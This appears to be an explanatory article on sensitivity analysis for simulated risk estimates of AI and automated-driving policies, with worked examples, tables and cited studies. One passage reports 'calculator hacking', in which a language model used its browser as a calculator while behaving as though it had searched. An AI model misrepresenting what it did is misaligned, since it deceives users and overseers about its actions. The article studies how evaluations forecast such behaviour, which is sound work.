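# Sensitivity analysis of scenario parameters in simulated evaluations of AI policies

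## Simulated tests of AI policies and the risk figures they report

Developers of self-driving cars, software agents and other AI systems use simulation to estimate how often a system will cause harm. A computer program generates artificial situations, the AI system acts in them, and evaluators count the bad outcomes. They usually report a single number, such as the probability of a collision per encounter with a hazard. That number depends on the simulation's settings, such as how fast the other cars go, how often a sensor fails and what users ask for. Sensitivity analysis of scenario parameters is the study of how strongly each setting affects the number.

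In this field, a policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses actions. Given what the system has observed so far, the policy determines its next action or the probability of each possible action. A braking controller follows a policy, and so does a language model that reads an error message and picks the next command to run. "Policy" can also mean a government's or company's rule about AI, such as a law that requires incident reports. Simulations run policies of the first kind, though rules of the second kind may well be based on the resulting risk figures.

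### Why evaluators simulate

Road testing of self-driving cars is slow because crashes are rare. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, cite a calculation that testers would need to drive a car more than 11 billion miles on the road to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than an average human driver.

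A single hazard makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks elsewhere. One of their examples is a partially blocked lane: the vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car must notice the obstacle in time. Suppose this happens once in 50 hours of driving, a failure to react always ends in a collision, and one such collision in ten is fatal. If the designers allow this hazard one fatal accident per billion hours, the system may fail in at most one encounter in two million. To support so low a figure by trial alone, they would need about two million encounters without a failure, which at one per 50 hours means 100 million hours of driving. Re-enacting the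 scene two million times on a test track is no more practical. (Werling and colleagues chose their numbers for clarity and warn against reading them as BMW's real ones.)

Testing a software agent can also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A coding agent inspects a company's code, edits files and sends network requests, sometimes through hundreds of "tool calls" in one session, so an unreleased model with access to live systems could leak data or break something. The researchers therefore had a second language model simulate the tools by writing a plausible reply to each command. They gave it the record of the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A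 third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Pure guessing would give 50%.

### From a description in words to a set of runs

Engineers who test automated vehicles describe a test situation at three levels of detail, named and defined in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018). A functional scenario describes the situation in words, for example that a car follows a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and gives each a range. The curve becomes a radius, the lanes get a width, the two vehicles get positions along the road, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's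 position is greater than the car's. A concrete scenario picks one value for every variable, and only this kind of scenario can run on a computer. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, "high speed" becomes a range of 10 to 20 metres per second in the logical scenario and 15 metres per second in the concrete one.

Scenario parameters are the quantities that receive ranges at the second level and values at the third. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer treat probability distributions over the ranges as optional. A tester who only wants to find a crash does not need them and can search the ranges for values that produce one. But estimating a probability of failure requires stating how often each combination of values occurs. The scenario generator is the part of a simulation that draws situations from such a stated distribution. Werling and colleagues start with hazards described in words, turn them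 into parameter intervals, replace the intervals with a joint distribution, and then draw from it at random.

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026), which proposes a general scheme for evaluating AI policies by repeated simulation, requires the same separation. It supports deliberate searches for failures, but says reported rates must come from a declared distribution, so that finding failures is not taken to mean that failures are likely. OpenAI's data suggest that the difference matters in practice. Williams and colleagues tried to predict whether particular kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common with each new model. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, a random sample of past conversations gave the right direction in 12, while prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble before gave it in 7.

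Choosing a distribution of test inputs is harder for language models than for cars. Engineers can measure the speeds and distances in a car's surroundings, but a language model's input is text, and nobody has a natural distribution over all possible texts. Williams and colleagues take their distribution from users' conversations with the previous model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead construct one by using a separate language model to map points in a simpler mathematical space to prompts, so that an explicit rule determines any prompt's chance of selection. Both choices are defensible, but a failure rate under one may not resemble the rate under the other.

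Once the generator has produced a situation, the policy acts in it until a fixed stopping point. One such run is a rollout, and its sequence of states and actions is its trajectory. Two rollouts that begin identically can still differ, because the policy and other parts of the simulated world may behave randomly. For example, a language model can give a harmless answer to a question a thousand times and a harmful one the next. For this reason, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises evaluations that sample only one or a few answers per question.

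### Three ways to summarise the runs

The evaluator must now summarize *N* independent rollouts, with trajectories τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_N. A study's headline estimate is the risk figure it reports at the end. Three types are common, and in Duffey's scheme they take essentially the following form.

Probability of failure: p̂ = (1/N) × the sum of F(τᵢ) over all N rollouts

Expected loss: m̂ = (1/N) × the sum of L(τᵢ) over all N rollouts

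Conditional value at risk: CVaR̂ = (1/K) × the sum of L(τᵢ) over the K rollouts with L(τᵢ) ≥ q

The index *i* numbers the rollouts, and a hat marks an estimate. F(τᵢ) equals 1 if rollout *i* broke a stated rule (for example, by causing a collision or leaking a password) and 0 if it did not, so p̂ is the fraction of rollouts that failed. L(τᵢ) is the loss in rollout *i*, on a scale the evaluator chooses, such as money, injuries or negative utility. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, where the evaluator chooses α in advance, for instance 0.05. The threshold *q* is the 1 − α quantile of the losses, which separates the worst fraction α of rollouts from the rest, and *K* is the number of rollouts with a loss of at least *q*.

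If 95 of 100 rollouts cause no loss, four cause a loss of 10 and one causes a loss of 60, the expected loss is 1. The CVaR at α = 0.05 is the average of the five worst runs, which is 20. If failure means a loss above 50, the probability of failure is 0.01. Reporting only the expected loss would hide that the harm is concentrated in a few runs, so Duffey requires a policy to stay under set limits on both failure probability and CVaR before its average performance is considered.

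The BMW example slightly refines the first formula. Instead of 0 or 1, each rollout contributes the probability that a collision at the simulated speed would severely or fatally injure someone. With 100,000 rollouts, Werling and colleagues obtain a probability of 5.60 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At one encounter per 50 hours, that is 1.12 such accidents per million hours. Human drivers in the same example cause 0.15 per million hours from all hazards together, so the design fails and the engineers have to change it.

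### What the confidence interval covers

Werling and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval with their estimate, which converts to about 0.90 to 1.34 accidents per million hours. It measures sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from running a finite number of rollouts. Its half-width is 1.96 × s/√N, where *s* is the standard deviation of the results across rollouts and *N* is the number of rollouts. A hundred times as many rollouts would therefore make the interval ten times narrower, roughly 1.10 to 1.14 if the central estimate stayed the same. Computing time is cheap enough that an evaluator can make this interval about as narrow as they like.

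Werling and colleagues state that the narrow interval contains the risk defined by their model in 95% of simulation runs. The model takes one encounter per 50 hours as given. If the fleet data behind this figure would also fit one encounter per 100 hours, or one per 25, the headline estimate could lie anywhere between 0.56 and 2.24. More simulation, even ten million rollouts, would not narrow that range. This uncertainty about the right values of the scenario parameters is called parameter uncertainty, and reducing it requires better data about the world.

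Structural assumptions are choices built into the simulation that no parameter represents. The BMW design has three kinds of sensor (camera, lidar and radar) and brakes when at least two of them detect an obstacle. In a simplified calculation, Werling and colleagues suppose that the three sensors missed a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. They estimate each sensor's failure probability as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), a cautious formula that does not treat zero misses as proof of perfection, and so get 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that two or more miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Now suppose instead that the misses have shared causes, so that any pedestrian invisible to a better sensor is invisible to the worse ones too. Two sensors then fail together in 2 encounters out of 1,002, about 180 times as often. The individual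 failure rates are the same in both cases. Independence is an assumption about how they combine, and the simple model has no dial for it. (The engineers do try to earn the assumption, by training the sensors' software on separate data sets, and they recommend modelling shared causes explicitly where anyone can identify them.)

Errors of this last kind can be large in real forecasts. OpenAI's team predicted how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain the gap, because at the higher rate, chance would typically move a count from 100,000 replies by about six in either direction. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on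 its own users' conversations, so that changes in what people asked could not affect the result. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that with a perfectly faithful environment, their worst error across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Simulation specialists call the error that comes from estimated inputs "input uncertainty". *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) warns that it can overwhelm simulation error, which comes from the finite number of runs, and that ignoring it may lead to unfounded confidence in expensive decisions. *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (2015) separates the error in a simulated CVaR into the same two sources. Methods exist for intervals that cover both, and *Quantifying Distributional Input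 Uncertainty via Inflated Kolmogorov-Smirnov Confidence Band* (2024) extends them to the whole distribution of outcomes. These wider intervals still assume that the structure of the simulation is correct. Evaluations of AI policies often report only the narrower intervals that cover simulation error. The intervals in Duffey's two-regime example, for instance, reflect only the finite number of rollouts, though the same paper states explicitly that every result is conditional on the scenario generator.

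Engineers also distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the world itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. Aleatory uncertainty is easy to confuse with sampling error, which arises from averaging over that randomness with a limited number of rollouts. Running more rollouts reduces sampling error, but whether a pedestrian steps out tomorrow is still random.

### Uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis

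An evaluator who accepts that the parameters are uncertain can ask how uncertain the headline estimate is as a result, or which parameters cause that uncertainty. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, distinguish the methods that answer these questions. Uncertainty analysis answers the first by running the model many times with inputs varied over their plausible ranges and examining the spread of results. Sensitivity analysis answers the second by dividing that spread among the inputs, and might show that one of them accounts for 70% of it. Modellers often confuse the two terms. In economics especially, "sensitivity analysis" commonly means checking whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions, which is uncertainty analysis by these definitions.

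Sensitivity analysis has two main uses here. The first, which Saltelli and colleagues call factor prioritisation, is to find the inputs most worth studying. If the encounter rate accounts for most of the spread in the BMW figure, the money should go to fleet data before another thousand trials on the test track. The second, factor fixing, is to find inputs that matter so little that the evaluator can fix each at a single value.

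Werling and colleagues show something like both when they plot the injury risk in their rollouts against the inputs. The risk depended mainly on the car's initial speed, because at higher speeds the sensors detected the obstacle later and the car needed longer to stop. The engineers responded by limiting how much faster the car may go than the traffic in the next lane. The accuracy of the braking control hardly mattered, which makes it a candidate for fixing at a constant value. The plots could rank only the inputs that varied from one rollout to the next, so they would not show the effect of a constant such as the encounter rate, which enters the calculation after the simulation has finished.

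## Changing one scenario parameter at a time

The direct way to find out whether a constant such as the encounter rate in the BMW example matters is to change it, rerun the simulation and compare the results. One-at-a-time analysis does this for each parameter in turn while keeping the others at their baseline values. A small example shows how much this method can reveal or miss.

### A simulation that can be solved by hand

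Duffey illustrates his scheme with a system that runs for 20 steps. The system starts in a normal regime and at each step has a probability *p* = 0.02 of entering an adverse regime, which it never leaves. The adverse regime represents any rare but lasting problem, such as a cascading fault or the start of an attack.

Two policies operate in this world. Policy A always acts aggressively and earns 1.2 units of utility per normal step, while Policy B always acts cautiously and earns 1.0. Both lose 2.0 units per adverse step, and A loses another 10 units once, when the adverse regime begins. A rollout counts as a failure if its total utility is −40 or less.

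Neither policy reacts to what happens, so the only random quantity is the step *k* at which the adverse regime begins. A rollout then has *k* − 1 normal steps and 21 − *k* adverse ones, and the totals are:

U_A = 1.2(k − 1) − 2.0(21 − k) − 10

U_B = 1.0(k − 1) − 2.0(21 − k)

For *k* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, policy A ends with −50, −46.8, −43.6, −40.4 and −37.2. It therefore fails whenever the adverse regime begins within the first four steps. The chance of getting through four steps without a change of regime is (1 − p)⁴, which gives:

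P_A = 1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.0776

Policy B ends with −40 if the adverse regime begins at the first step and −37 if it begins at the second. It fails only in the first case, so P_B = p = 0.02.

Duffey estimated the same probabilities from 200,000 rollouts per policy and got 0.07818 and 0.02035. Both are about one standard error from the exact values, so the simulation agrees with the exact calculation. The two policies have almost the same expected utility (8.753 for A and 8.874 for B in the simulation). Duffey's point is that they can be distinguished only by the bad tail, where A exceeds the risk limits and B does not.

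B's worst possible total is exactly −40, so B could never fail if failure were defined as "less than −40" instead of "−40 or less".

### Smooth changes and jumps

As an evaluator would expect, the failure probabilities of A and B change roughly in proportion to *p*. Halving *p* to 0.01 lowers A's to 0.0394 and B's to 0.01, and doubling *p* to 0.04 raises them to 0.1507 and 0.04.

The utility of an adverse step behaves differently:

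| Utility per adverse step | A fails if the adverse regime begins by step | A's failure probability | B fails if it begins by step | B's failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.9 | 3 | 0.0588 | never | 0 |
| −2.0 (baseline) | 4 | 0.0776 | 1 | 0.0200 |
| −2.1 | 4 | 0.0776 | 1 | 0.0200 |
| −2.2 | 5 | 0.0961 | 2 | 0.0396 |

The failure cutoff causes the jumps. A rollout can end with only 21 different totals, one for each possible *k* and one for a run that stays normal throughout. Near the cutoff, these totals are about three units apart. Making the adverse regime slightly worse lowers the totals slightly, but the failure probability changes only when one of them reaches −40. The failure probability then rises by the full probability of that total, nearly two percentage points. For A, this happens when the utility per adverse step passes about −1.976 and again at about −2.175. For B,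 it happens at exactly −2.0, the baseline value.

B's published 95% interval, 0.01973 to 0.02089, covers only sampling error. Making one assumed number 5% milder changes the true value from 0.02 to zero, far outside that interval.

Duffey requires evaluators to report sensitivity analyses over key scenario parameters but gives no sensitivity figures for this example. He states that modest increases in the frequency or severity of the adverse regime can greatly affect tail risk while leaving expected utility largely unchanged. The formulas support his claim for severity but not for frequency. At −2.2 per adverse step, B's failure probability nearly doubles while its expected utility falls only from 8.86 to 8.12. Raising *p* from 0.02 to 0.03 increases B's failure probability by half, but it also cuts B's expected utility by more than half, to 4.25.

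### Derivatives, elasticities and tornado charts

One way to express the effect of a single parameter is the derivative ∂y/∂x, the rate at which the output *y* changes as the input *x* changes, with every other input held fixed. For policy A, ∂P_A/∂p = 4(1 − p)³, which is about 3.76 at the baseline, so increasing *p* by 0.001 adds roughly 0.0038 to the failure probability.

Derivatives depend on units, so nobody can directly compare one taken per metre with one taken per second. The elasticity removes the units:

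elasticity = (x / y) × (∂y/∂x)

Elasticity is the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input. The elasticity with respect to *p* is 0.97 for A and exactly 1 for B. A's elasticity with respect to the adverse utility is zero at the baseline, because A's failure probability is flat between the jumps. An analyst who relied on this figure would conclude that the severity of the adverse regime does not matter. B's elasticity with respect to the adverse utility is undefined at the baseline, because the baseline is at a jump.

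A tornado chart avoids this trap by using larger changes. It has a horizontal bar for each input, which shows how far the output moves when the analyst lowers and raises that input by a set amount. With the longest bar on top the chart narrows towards the bottom, hence the name. Saltelli and colleagues found such charts to be common in medical research. The bars for the two-regime example, with each input moved by 5% in both directions, would cover these ranges:

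| Input | Baseline | Range of A's failure probability | Range of B's failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility per adverse step | −2.0 | 0.0588 to 0.0776 | 0 to 0.0200 |
| One-time penalty | −10 | 0.0588 to 0.0776 | does not apply |
| Chance of entering the adverse regime, *p* | 0.02 | 0.0739 to 0.0814 | 0.0190 to 0.0210 |
| Utility per normal step | 1.2 for A, 1.0 for B | no change | no change |

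The order of the bars depends on the size of the change. If the analyst changes each input by only 1%, *p* is the only one that affects A. At 5%, *p* has the shortest of A's three bars. If the evidence only places *p* somewhere between 0.01 and 0.04, its bar runs from 0.0394 to 0.1507 and is much longer than the others. Changing every input by the same percentage is convenient, but it treats a well-measured quantity and a guess as equally uncertain. The bars are more informative when each range reflects what is known about that input.

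In a simulation too large to solve by hand, noise can also distort the bars. Suppose an evaluator runs policy A 10,000 times at *p* = 0.020 and 10,000 times at *p* = 0.021, and the true difference in failure probability is 0.0038. With separate random draws for the two batches, the standard error of the estimated difference is also 0.0038, so the evaluator may well see no effect or even one in the wrong direction. Duffey recommends "common random numbers" for comparing policies, which means using the same random draws for both. This also works for comparing two settings of a parameter. Here it would cut the standard error to about 0.0006, because the two batches would differ only in rollouts where the change in *p* changed whether the policy failed.

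### The unexplored corners

One-at-a-time analysis has a more basic limitation even without noise, because the effect of one parameter can depend on the value of another. This is called an interaction. At the baseline, B's failure probability is proportional to *p*. When the adverse utility is −1.9 per step, B never fails, so *p* has no effect. Doubling *p* alone adds 0.0200 to B's failure probability, and worsening the adverse utility to −2.2 alone adds 0.0196. Adding both effects to the baseline gives a failure probability of 0.0596, but the actual figure when both parameters change is 0.0784. One-at-a-time analysis cannot detect this difference because it never makes both changes together.

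In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Annoni use geometry to show how little of the parameter space an analysis explores when it changes one parameter at a time. If each parameter is rescaled so that its range has length one, the possible combinations of three parameters form a cube with the baseline at its centre. Moving one parameter to the end of its range leads from the centre to the middle of a face, never to a corner, so every point tested lies within the sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten parameters, the corresponding sphere fills 0.25% of the corresponding cube, so the analysis leaves more than 99.75% of the combinations unexplored. Even within the sphere, it tests only points on ten lines through the centre.

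The percentage does not measure how wrong the results are. If the parameters' effects simply add up, moving each parameter across its range reveals all of them, however little of the cube it covers. Any finite set of runs is only a set of points, but if 21 combinations of ten parameters were chosen at random, nearly all of them would probably fall outside the sphere, where combinations of unusual values lie. The argument therefore has force when interactions are strong, which is a reasonable worry in safety work because an accident may need high speed, a wet road and a late detection all at once.

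Saltelli and colleagues took the 20 most cited journal articles from 2012 to 2017 in each of 19 subject areas that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty, and reviewed the 280 that were suitable. By their count, 42% failed to explore the space of inputs properly. Their breakdown by method differs slightly: 34% changed one input at a time, 41% used global methods, which change the inputs together or repeat the exercise at many points, and 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. Only 7% used a model that was demonstrably linear, the case in which the reviewers accept one-at-a-time analysis. The share with inadequate methods depends on how one treats papers with unclear models or methods. It would exceed 20% even if every model of unclear form were linear, and would reach 65% on the harshest reading. The review ends in 2017 and covers science in general, so it provides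 no rate for evaluations of AI policies.

### Two simulations from 2026

Two recent studies that combine language models with simulated societies make one change at a time to support their main results, though neither estimates an AI policy's probability of failure.

In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked whether companies would adopt AI more readily if they could insure against the losses it causes. They simulated 300 firms over 300 days. A language model decided for each firm whether to use AI tools and whether to buy insurance, and the losses came from mistakes an AI agent made while doing office tasks in an isolated workspace. At the end, averaged over three random seeds, 84.38% of firms used AI when insurance was available and 74.97% when it was not, a gap of 9.41 percentage points. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so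 runs with the same seed share their random draws.

For the sensitivity analysis, the researchers used one seed and tested a low and a high setting for each of seven parts of the model, making 14 changes in all. They moved the productivity of AI, the size of its losses and the price of insurance by about 10% each way, and also varied the generosity of the policies, the density of the network between firms, the spread of panic and the persistence of memory. They ran the simulation with and without insurance for each change. Adoption was always higher with insurance, by 3.85 to 12.59 points.

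This is decent evidence that the direction of the effect does not depend on a precise value of any one of these settings, but poor evidence about which settings matter. Without any parameter changes, the gaps for the three seeds were 5.92, 13.38 and 8.93 points, a spread nearly as wide as that of the 14 altered runs. If the paper lists these gaps in the same order as the seeds, the baseline for the seed used in the sensitivity analysis was 5.92, and 13 of the 14 changes increased it, including both cheaper and more expensive insurance and both larger and smaller AI losses. A more natural explanation than 13 real effects is that any small disturbance alters the firms' later behavior, and that the differences are largely run-to-run variation. Repeating each change with several seeds would have shown whether this is right.

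The choice of parameters also limits the result. Insurance matters most for extreme losses, and Yuan and colleagues multiply the worst ones by up to 13, but they never vary the formula for this multiplier. They also never combine unfavourable settings, such as expensive insurance with weak cover.

Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026), in *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, simulated a care home with 30 residents over 200 days. Every seven days a language model assessed the loneliest residents, and fixed formulas used its assessments to adjust the amount of social events and home visits. Average loneliness at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.607, compared with 0.717 with no help and 0.687 when the language model set the amounts directly.

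The researchers then tested three numbers in the formulas, with two alternative values for each, on two seeds that they had not used in development. The first number was the share of high-risk residents above which social events could increase. The second was the priority score that the language model had to give a type of help before the formulas expanded it. The third was the cap on the size of each adjustment. Five of the six changes left average loneliness unchanged at 0.636. The sixth, raising the priority score threshold from 0.75 to 0.85, increased it to 0.680.

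Changing the risk threshold had no effect because the formula increases social events only if the share of high-risk residents and the priority score both exceed their thresholds, and the priority score for social events never did. The cap appears in the same unused formula, which would explain why changing it had no effect either. The test does not show whether the risk threshold matters when the priority threshold is lower, because it did not change both parameters together.

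The three numbers are also parameters of the policy, not the scenario. The analysis varied these design choices but kept the simulated world fixed, including how fast loneliness grows and how much a visit helps. Its baseline of 0.636 is also hard to reconcile with the headline result of 0.607, which averages four seeds, including the two used here. The other two seeds would have to average about 0.58, and the standard deviation across all four would then exceed the reported 0.020. The sensitivity runs may therefore come from a slightly different version of the simulation.

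### Why the method survives

One reason to change one parameter at a time is that it requires relatively few runs. With *k* parameters and a low and a high setting for each, the analyst needs 2*k* + 1 sets of rollouts, including the baseline. This matters when each run is slow. One run of the care-home simulation takes 15 to 20 minutes. The six main runs of the insurance simulation involved 262,563 decisions and negotiation rounds by a language model, or about 44,000 per run. At that rate, the 28 runs for its sensitivity analysis would have involved roughly 1.2 million.

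The results are also easy to interpret. As Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge, when only one input has changed, any change in the output must come from that input (provided noise is under control). Changing many inputs together also makes the model more likely to crash or misbehave. Saltelli and colleagues count this as an advantage of global methods, since a crash exposes a bug, but a team with a deadline may prefer fewer crashes.

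Changing one parameter at a time is useful even when interactions are strong, because sweeping a parameter in small steps shows the shape of its effect, including any jumps. A sweep of the adverse utility from −1.8 to −2.2 would have shown that B's failure probability jumps when the utility changes slightly from the value behind the published result. A global method that reports one summary number per input could easily hide this jump.

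### Morris's repair

Much of the trouble comes from the single baseline. In 1991, the statistician Max Morris proposed a way to keep the simple one-at-a-time comparison but repeat it from many starting points, in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. The procedure, which mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, a guide from a statistical software project, sets out in detail, goes as follows:

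1. Rescale every input so that its range runs from 0 to 1, and divide the range into a few evenly spaced levels.
2. Pick a random point on the resulting grid and run the simulation there.
3. Change one input by a fixed step Δ, run the simulation again, and divide the change in the output by Δ. The result is the elementary effect of that input.
4. Leave that input at its new value, change the next one, and continue until every input has moved once. For *k* inputs this takes *k* + 1 runs.
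5. Repeat the whole process from *R* random starting points.

In symbols, the elementary effect of input *i* at the point *x* is:

EE_i = [f(x₁, …, x_i + Δ, …, x_k) − f(x)] / Δ

where *f* is the output of the simulation. Each elementary effect is a local measure, like a derivative. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) explains that the repetition across the range is what makes the method global.

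The analyst has *R* elementary effects for each input and summarises them with a mean and a standard deviation, σ. Morris used the ordinary mean, but if an input raises the output in some parts of the input space and lowers it in others, the effects cancel, and an important input can have a mean near zero. Campolongo and colleagues later proposed averaging the absolute values instead, and this measure, μ*, is now the usual basis for ranking inputs.

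Policy B illustrates the method. Suppose *p* can be 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 or 0.04, and the loss per adverse step can be 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 or 2.2. A common choice of step for four levels is Δ = 2/3, which moves *p* by 0.02 and the loss by 0.2. The first sequence starts with *p* = 0.01 and a loss of 1.9, where B never fails. Raising *p* to 0.03 changes nothing, so its elementary effect is 0. Raising the loss to 2.1 then increases the failure probability from 0 to 0.03, an elementary effect of 0.03 ÷ (2/3) = 0.045. The second sequence starts from the published baseline, with *p* = 0.02 and a loss of 2.0. Raising the loss to 2.2 increases the failure probability from 0.0200 to 0.0396, an effect of 0.029. Raising *p* to 0.04 then increases it to 0.0784, an effect of 0.058. The same change in *p* had no effect in the first sequence but a large one in the second. An analysis around a single baseline misses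 this interaction.

With only two inputs, it is possible to work out all eight elementary effects of each:

| Input | Mean absolute effect, μ* | Standard deviation, σ | σ / μ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per adverse step | 0.037 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| Chance of entering the adverse regime, *p* | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.70 |

Over these ranges the two inputs matter about equally. The ratio in the last column shows how much each input's effect varies across the ranges. *Time-varying sensitivity analysis for mixing in chaotic flows* (2025) uses the rule of thumb that a ratio of up to 0.1 indicates a nearly linear effect, and a ratio between 0.1 and 1 indicates an effect that mostly goes in one direction. A ratio of 1 or more indicates a strongly irregular effect or strong interactions with other inputs. Both ratios here are in the middle band, as expected, since raising either input never lowers B's risk.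 But a large σ cannot show whether an input has a curved effect of its own or interacts with others. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) therefore sorts inputs into only three groups: those with negligible effects, those with large linear effects and no interactions, and those with large effects that are non-linear, interacting or both.

The method takes a moderate amount of computation, (*k* + 1) × *R* sets of rollouts for *k* inputs and *R* starting points. mogp-emulator cites recent practice of 10 to 50 starting points and advises against fewer than 10 when there are more than about 10 inputs. With 10 starting points, varying the seven parts of the insurance model would take 80 settings, or 160 runs if each setting is run with and without insurance. That is nearly six times as many runs as the researchers made, and would require about seven million model decisions.

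Morris designed his method for deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same inputs, but rollouts of an AI policy are random. If a parameter has no effect on policy A and the evaluator estimates each failure probability from 10,000 fresh rollouts, the two estimates in each comparison will still differ by chance. Because μ* averages the absolute values of these differences, they don't cancel out, and the parameter ends up with a μ* of about 0.0045, larger than some real effects might be. Common random numbers solve this problem in the two-regime example, where a parameter with no effect would have a μ* of exactly zero. They help less in a simulation like the insurance model, where a small disturbance can alter everything that follows. There, the evaluator needs to repeat runs with the same settings to learn how large a μ* chance alone produces.

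Morris's method ranks inputs but does not measure what share of the output's variation each one causes. It is mostly a filter, and *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that modellers often use it to pick out the influential parameters before running a more demanding analysis.

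## Changing all parameters together and dividing the variation among them

The more demanding analysis usually works with the variance of the output, its average squared distance from the mean. The evaluator gives every uncertain parameter a probability distribution, draws values for all of them at once, and splits the variance of the results among the parameters. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, by Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, traces the idea to 1905 and credits the mathematician Ilya Sobol' with the full framework, which he published in 1993. Analysts call the parameters' shares of the variance Sobol' indices.

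### Two shares for each parameter

Let *Y* be the output and X₁ to X_d the parameters. The first-order index of parameter *i* is:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | X_i] is the average output when X_i is fixed and all the other parameters vary. The index is large if this average changes a lot as X_i changes. The index equals the share of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned only the true value of X_i.

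The total-effect index reverses the situation:

S_Ti = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y)

X_~i stands for all the parameters except X_i. The total-effect index of X_i is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew the value of every parameter except X_i. It includes the effect of X_i alone and all its interactions with other parameters.

An evaluator needs the first-order index to decide where to collect better data. To decide which parameters to fix at a constant value, the evaluator needs the total-effect index, because a parameter with a first-order index of zero may still affect the results through interactions with other parameters.

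*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the index for the first purpose, in a model of AI progress that contains no AI policy. The model's output is whether AI progress keeps accelerating as AI takes over more of the research, and the answer is yes in 49% of draws. Learning the true rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run would resolve 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. That is roughly the reduction a forecaster would get if what she learned moved her probability from 49% to either 16% or 84%. The author concludes that better data on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run would be the most valuable next step.

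### Policy B in four cells

The two-regime example is small enough to compute both indices by hand. Suppose *p*, the chance of entering the adverse regime at each step, is either 0.01 or 0.04, and the utility per adverse step is either −1.9 or −2.2. All four combinations are equally likely. Policy B's failure probabilities are then:

| | Adverse utility −1.9 | Adverse utility −2.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
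| *p* = 0.01 | 0 | 0.0199 | 0.00995 |
| *p* = 0.04 | 0 | 0.0784 | 0.03920 |
| Average | 0 | 0.04915 | 0.02458 |

The variance of the four results is 0.001032. The two averages for *p*, in the last column, each lie 0.01463 from the overall mean, so their variance is 0.01463², or 0.000214. Dividing that by the total variance of 0.001032 gives a first-order index of 0.21. The two averages for the adverse utility each lie 0.02458 from the mean, which gives a variance of 0.000604 and an index of 0.59. The remaining 0.21 comes from the interaction. The three shares add up to 1.01 because of rounding.

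| Input | First-order index | Interaction | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering the adverse regime, *p* | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Utility per adverse step | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The total effects add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

*p* would appear irrelevant in a one-at-a-time test that starts from *p* = 0.01 and an adverse utility of −1.9, although *p* contributes to 41% of the variance.

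### Why the shares add up

The decomposition works for any number of parameters as long as they are independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others. With two parameters, any output can be written as:

f(X₁, X₂) = f₀ + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₁₂(X₁, X₂)

The constant f₀ is the overall mean. The term f₁(X₁) is E[Y | X₁] − f₀, which is how much knowing X₁ changes the average, and f₂(X₂) is the same for X₂. The last term, f₁₂, is the remainder after the first three. In the cell with 0.0784, all four terms are positive, and 0.0246 + 0.0146 + 0.0246 + 0.0146 = 0.0784.

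Each term after the constant averages to zero. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair of terms, so it remains to show that the covariances vanish. For f₁ and f₂, independence lets the average of the product split into a product of averages, which is 0 × 0. For f₁ and f₁₂, hold X₁ at any value and average over X₂. Because X₂ has the same distribution whatever X₁ is, f₂ still averages to zero, and so f₁₂ must as well. Multiplying by f₁, which is constant while X₁ is held fixed, changes nothing. The same argument covers f₂ and f₁₂, which leaves:

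Var(Y) = V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂

Dividing each term by Var(Y) gives its share of the variance. With *d* parameters there are 2^d − 1 terms, one for each non-empty group of parameters. Ten parameters give 1,023 terms, so analysts usually compute only the first-order and total-effect indices for each parameter.

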